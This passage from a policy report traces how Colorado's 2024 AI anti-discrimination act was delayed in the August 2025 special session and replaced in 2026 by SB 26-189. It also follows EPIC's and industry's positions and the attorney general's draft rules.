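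The letter did not explain the technical problem. A developer could easily identify the largest factors in a simple points-based score, but would find it harder to say which inputs mattered most in a complex model that combines hundreds. The objection therefore supports allowing approximate answers more than giving no explanation.

Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association also called the list infeasible and said it would burden small businesses without protecting consumers, TSS Colorado reported. The Sunshine Act removed the 2024 act's exemption for small deployers, but that exemption had covered internal checks that the new bill no longer required of anyone, not notices or explanations. The new list might still have been more work for small firms to produce.

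Nina DiSalvo, policy director of the Colorado advocacy group Towards Justice, replied that AI decisions could not be transparent without such explanations. Representative Titone defended placing greater responsibility on developers, telling Colorado Newsline that they "have the ultimate responsibility for what their AI does".

Andrew Wood of TechNet asked senators to amend the Sunshine Act. He preferred the House bill, calling it "a big step in the right direction" from the 2024 act, according to Colorado Politics. The Colorado Chamber's tech alliance wanted to amend both bills, according to *Tech Alliance Takes Positions on AI Legislation in 2025 Special Session* (2025). It was concerned about how the House bill divided responsibilities between developers and deployers.

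State agencies had their own reasons to object because the Sunshine Act applied to government decisions. TSS Colorado reported that Jeff Kraft of the state's economic development office and a leader of the state's technology office both called the disclosure requirements infeasible. Kraft said the House bill would protect people while allowing businesses to thrive. Charles Brennan of the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an advocacy group, countered that the House bill "masquerades as a consumer-protection bill" while shielding technology companies from accountability.

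The agencies could point to the introduced bill's cost to the state, which would be at least $4.4 million in the first year and $7.1 million in the second. Legislative Council Staff assumed that the courts' probation service would have to send disclosures to about 71,000 people a year. If a tenth of them challenged the findings and each case took 90 minutes, the service would need six more full-time staff for the challenges alone.

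Rodriguez amended the bill to exempt public bodies from the 20-item list and the access and correction duties if people could get the information through an open records request. The total estimate did not fall. JBC Staff (2025), who advise the legislature's Joint Budget Committee, put the first-year cost at $4.8 million after the amendments, partly because agencies had supplied new information. The second-year estimate remained about $7.1 million. By comparison, Legislative Council Staff expected the House bill to save about $35,000 in the first year. The Sunshine Act's cost was a weakness in a session called to close a budget gap, although much of that cost came from informing people about government decisions that affected them.

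The Senate committee approved the Sunshine Act 4–3 on a party-line vote, with Democrats in favor. That evening, a House committee approved HB 25B-1008 by 8–5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary HB25B-1008* (2025). Five Republicans and three Democrats, including Lindstedt, voted for it. Both bills went to their chambers' appropriations committees, and Lindstedt said the House sponsors hoped to begin working toward a compromise.

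## Why only a delay passed, and which protections survived in 2026

Both of the August 2025 bills on which EPIC testified were eventually reduced to delays of the 2024 act. The House amended its bill first, on August 24, replacing all of HB 25B-1008 with a delay from February 1 to October 1, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's amended text. Senator Rodriguez was still trying to pass a full replacement for the act, the AI Sunshine Act (SB 25B-004).

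### How the compromise failed

By that night, Rodriguez thought he had a deal. He had given up the list of 20 characteristics that technology companies called infeasible and had offered to delay the 2024 act by three months, according to Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. The deal would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and deployers shared liability, according to Wilson's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*.

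The deal collapsed over the liability provision. The committee's version made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, with a safe harbor for developers whose customers misused the system. Simon reported that Rodriguez removed the safe harbor during the Senate debate. Without it, if the Aurora landlord's refusal had been discriminatory, the software company might have owed the renter the full loss even if the landlord had ignored the company's instructions.

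This divided companies that sell AI systems from organizations that buy them. Schools and hospitals usually can't inspect the software they buy, so they have good reason to want the developer to share the cost of a violation. Developers have good reason to want a defense against misuse, since they can't watch how every customer uses their products.

Rodriguez said that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had agreed to the deal and that only the large technology companies had refused, because of the liability. He did not mention hospitals, although EPIC had counted them among the negotiators. BSA, the software trade association, confirmed that it disliked the deal, but its policy director, Meghan Pensyl, told Wilson only that the proposal "fell short".

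Rodriguez withdrew the liability amendment on Monday, August 25, but the deal still failed. He told senators that the technology industry would rather go back to the 2024 law. That law included the duty of care and the impact assessments that companies had spent a year opposing, but it did not include joint and several liability, and companies could expect another chance to change it before it took effect.

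Rodriguez then replaced the contents of his 13-page bill with a change of date. The Colorado General Assembly enacted the revised bill, SB 25B-004, which changes the date throughout the act from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026 and alters nothing else of substance. Its title still includes the phrase "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems", although the bill does not increase transparency.

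The Senate passed the bill 29–3 and the House 48–14, with some Democrats opposed in each chamber. Representative Titone withdrew as a sponsor once the bill did nothing but delay the law. Representatives Lindstedt and Carter, who had sponsored a separate House bill, joined as sponsors. Their House bill never received a final vote in that chamber, probably because by then it would also only have delayed the law, to a date three months later.

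### The lobbying and two readings of the delay

Axios used state records to count more than 100 companies and organizations that hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill. Amazon, major health care companies and a coalition of technology chief executives each hired several. Simon quotes these figures and later attributes all the lobbyists to "the industry", but the count covers everyone who hired a lobbyist on the bill, whichever side they took. It therefore doesn't show how much of the pressure came from technology companies.

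Serena Oduro, policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, saw the delay as a concession to industry. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) argued that it gave companies another legislative session to weaken the law or have it repealed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, supported the delay in a letter to Governor Polis, saying that the original law would have placed "an immense burden on all businesses" and that legislators now had time to find workable solutions that still protected consumers (CCIA, 2025).

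Simon disagreed that the industry had won anything, since every duty in the law survived, and predicted that wholesale changes would soon be "practically impossible". Oduro's forecast was more accurate, as legislators replaced the law in the 2026 regular session, which ended about seven weeks before the new effective date.

### What SB 26-189 kept

The replacement began in a working group that Polis convened on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The group, whose meetings were not fully public, released a draft in March 2026, and Rodriguez introduced a nearly identical bill on May 1, according to Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). A Senate committee approved it unanimously four days later, and Polis signed it on May 14. The sponsors listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*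 include Titone, Lindstedt, Carter and Senator Baisley, the Republican who had tried to delay the law a year earlier.

The table compares the main protections in the three texts. The Sunshine Act column describes the version the Senate committee approved on August 21, 2025.

| Protection | SB 24-205 | AI Sunshine Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Yes | No | No |
| Risk program | Yes, with an exemption for some small deployers | No | No |
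| Impact assessment | Yes, with the same exemption | No, but developers had to analyze legal risks | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes, with the system's purpose and the nature of the decision | Yes, with the developer, product, version and stage of use | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation | Main reasons for an adverse decision, the system's role, and the type and source of data | Types and sources of data, and up to 20 influential characteristics | The decision and the system's role; data types and sources on request |
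| Correction | Yes | Yes | Yes, for facts but not scores or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | No | On request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable |
| Private suit | No | No new right | No new right |

The Sunshine Act, which EPIC had supported, already lacked all three internal checks at the top of the table. The failure of the August deal therefore did not deprive Coloradans of those protections, unless the 2024 act would otherwise have taken effect unchanged. Compared with the Sunshine Act, SB 26-189 dropped the list of influential characteristics, the developers' legal analysis and joint liability, but it restored human review.

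The Sunshine Act would have let the Aurora renter correct the false eviction record but not reopen the refusal, while SB 26-189 allows both. Whoever reviews the refusal must have authority to overturn it, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The 2024 act did not define human review in this much detail. But under SB 26-189, a landlord can decline a review that would not be commercially reasonable.

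The required explanation is weaker than in 2024. The landlord must describe the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days of refusing the renter. The renter can then ask for the product's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The landlord no longer has to state the main reasons for the refusal.

SB 26-189 also changed which systems are covered. The 2024 act covered systems whose output assisted in a decision and could alter the result. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This is closer to the wording BSA wanted, but the law lists scoring and ranking among the ways to affect an outcome, so the Denver employer's résumé software is probably still covered.

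The law no longer covers decisions about legal services. Hospitals and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are largely exempt except when they make employment decisions. They must give patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies, plus fuller disclosures if a system helps determine eligibility for financial assistance. The law treats insurers subject to Colorado's separate insurance statute as compliant in their insurance business. It also excludes fraud prevention but has no general exemption for small businesses.

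Developers got most of what they wanted on liability, the question that ended the August talks. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer in proportion to their responsibility, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. The law creates no new joint and several liability. Deployers gained some protection too, because a developer generally can't use a contract to make them pay for discrimination that the developer caused.

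### EPIC's verdict and the case for the rewrite

EPIC published its assessment on the day Polis signed the bill. It said the law had lost the duty of care, risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It described the remaining rights as limited, noted that many industries likely to use these systems were exempt, and repeated its 2024 objection that individuals could not sue. The text of the law supports all of this. EPIC did not mention that the explanation had also become weaker, or that the law now defined what a human reviewer must do.

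Supporters defended the bill mainly as a compromise that could pass. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, an advocacy group, had served on the working group. Fox told senators that every side had made concessions and warned that amendments might upset the balance. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber, another member of the working group, also testified in favor.

Rodriguez was less enthusiastic about his own bill. He blamed "massive amounts of money" from technology companies for the fate of the 2024 law, and said the new bill contained no testing and "just tells you an (automated) decision's been made", Colorado Newsline reported. After the Senate vote, he said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' press release, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, that people refused a job or a home deserved to know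 "what criteria went into that decision". The bill does not clearly require companies to disclose those criteria, since they can describe the software's role and the types of data without saying which criteria counted against someone.

Rodriguez did win one change to the working group's draft, which had given companies up to 90 days to fix, or "cure", a violation before the attorney general could act. The enacted law allows 60 days, lets the attorney general skip the cure period for knowing or repeated violations, and ends it in 2030.

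According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), some witnesses still wanted a private right of action because the attorney general's office had limited resources. The bill's budget supports their concern about resources. It gives the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little extra money, the office will probably depend on complaints, and people can complain only if they receive the notices.

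Federal pressure also influenced the rewrite. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that the 2024 act violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado Newsline reports that Attorney General Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, while *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked it with a temporary order on April 27. President Trump had already signed an executive order against "excessive" state regulation of AI, and Polis had supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on such laws. EPIC thought the rewrite might make some or all of xAI's claims moot because it removed many of the disputed provisions. The rewrite did not satisfy the Federal Trade Commission, according to the title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*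 (2026).

### What EPIC asked the attorney general to fix

SB 26-189 left much of its detail to rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027. On July 13, 2026, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for rules that would close loopholes legislators had left in the law.

EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay were mainly concerned about the definition of a consequential decision, which has nine exceptions. Their *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) asked for a list of examples that the law would cover, such as ranking workers for layoffs, placing students in gifted programs and limiting how often a patient receives care. It also asked for the rules to specify that a human "rubber stamp" does not exempt a decision from the law.

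One exception covers tools that only summarize or organize information for a human. The groups pointed out that a manager could ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT to score applicants, and they wanted the rules to state that the law covers this use. The statute already appears to cover it, because the exception does not apply if the system produces a score that materially influences the decision. An explicit example would still stop companies from arguing that a chatbot is only a summarizing tool.

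The groups also asked for fuller notices. The law lets a company post a general notice or link instead of telling each person, and the groups wanted any such posting to explain which personal information the system assesses and how much weight it carries. After an adverse decision, they wanted companies to disclose the specific data used, because the law's right to correction is of little use to someone like the Aurora renter if she can't see the error.

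Two other requests probably went beyond what rules can do. The groups wanted the person affected, rather than the company, to decide whether an outcome was adverse, but the statute defines the term by what the person was denied or charged. They also asked for risk assessments before a company uses a system. The attorney general may adopt rules to "implement and clarify" the law, but restoring a duty that legislators had just repealed would be hard to call clarification. The groups had a better argument under the Colorado Privacy Act, which separately requires some companies to assess how they process personal data.

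On the 60-day cure period, the groups argued that most violations can't be cured, because the job or apartment will have gone to someone else. The law supports a narrow reading of this provision, since it requires a chance to cure only if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. The groups also asked for a rule that would eventually end the cure period, and warned of an "unlimited" exemption from penalties. But they seem to have missed that the statute already repeals the cure period on January 1, 2030.

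Technology companies wanted the attorney general's rules to narrow the law. CCIA (2026) asked for a stricter test of material influence and cited California's rules, which apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. EPIC and its partners had asked the attorney general to keep the statutory definition.

### The proposed rules and the start date

On August 11, the Colorado attorney general's office published draft rules and asked the public to choose between two tests of material influence (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). Under either test, the office would presume that a score influenced a decision if the score concerned the applicant, the manager read it before deciding, and the outcome was consistent with it. The tests differ in how a company could rebut that presumption.

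Under the first, the Denver employer could show that the manager never saw the score, recorded an independent judgment before seeing it, or decided against it. A score would not count as trivial just because other factors mattered more. Under the second, the employer could show that the manager had also reviewed substantial other information that supported the decision, understood it, and had authority to decide.

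A manager who read the résumé as well as the score could often meet the second test, even if the score had changed the decision. The company would then judge for itself how much the software mattered, which would bring back much of the problem that EPIC's coalition had seen in the "controlling factor" test in 2024.

Another question in the notice was whether developers should have to disclose any test results or admit that they had done no testing. Such a rule would give deployers some idea of what they were buying, though it would not bring back impact assessments.

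The office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26. Kara Williams, who had testified for the Sunshine Act 14 months earlier, spoke for EPIC at the hearing. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step, but Williams said many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility", according to EPIC's account.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked that the duties begin no earlier than 12 months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office had kept the January 1 date and offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. The chamber objected that this promise would not bind the office. Consumers also have reason to worry about the promise, because a company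 that simply neglects to send notices might face no penalty at first.

As of early December 2026, the attorney general is not known to have announced the adoption of final rules. The start date is still January 1, 2027, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed on November 20. Legislators wrote that date into the statute, so the duties begin then even if the rules are late, and the attorney general probably can't postpone them by rule.
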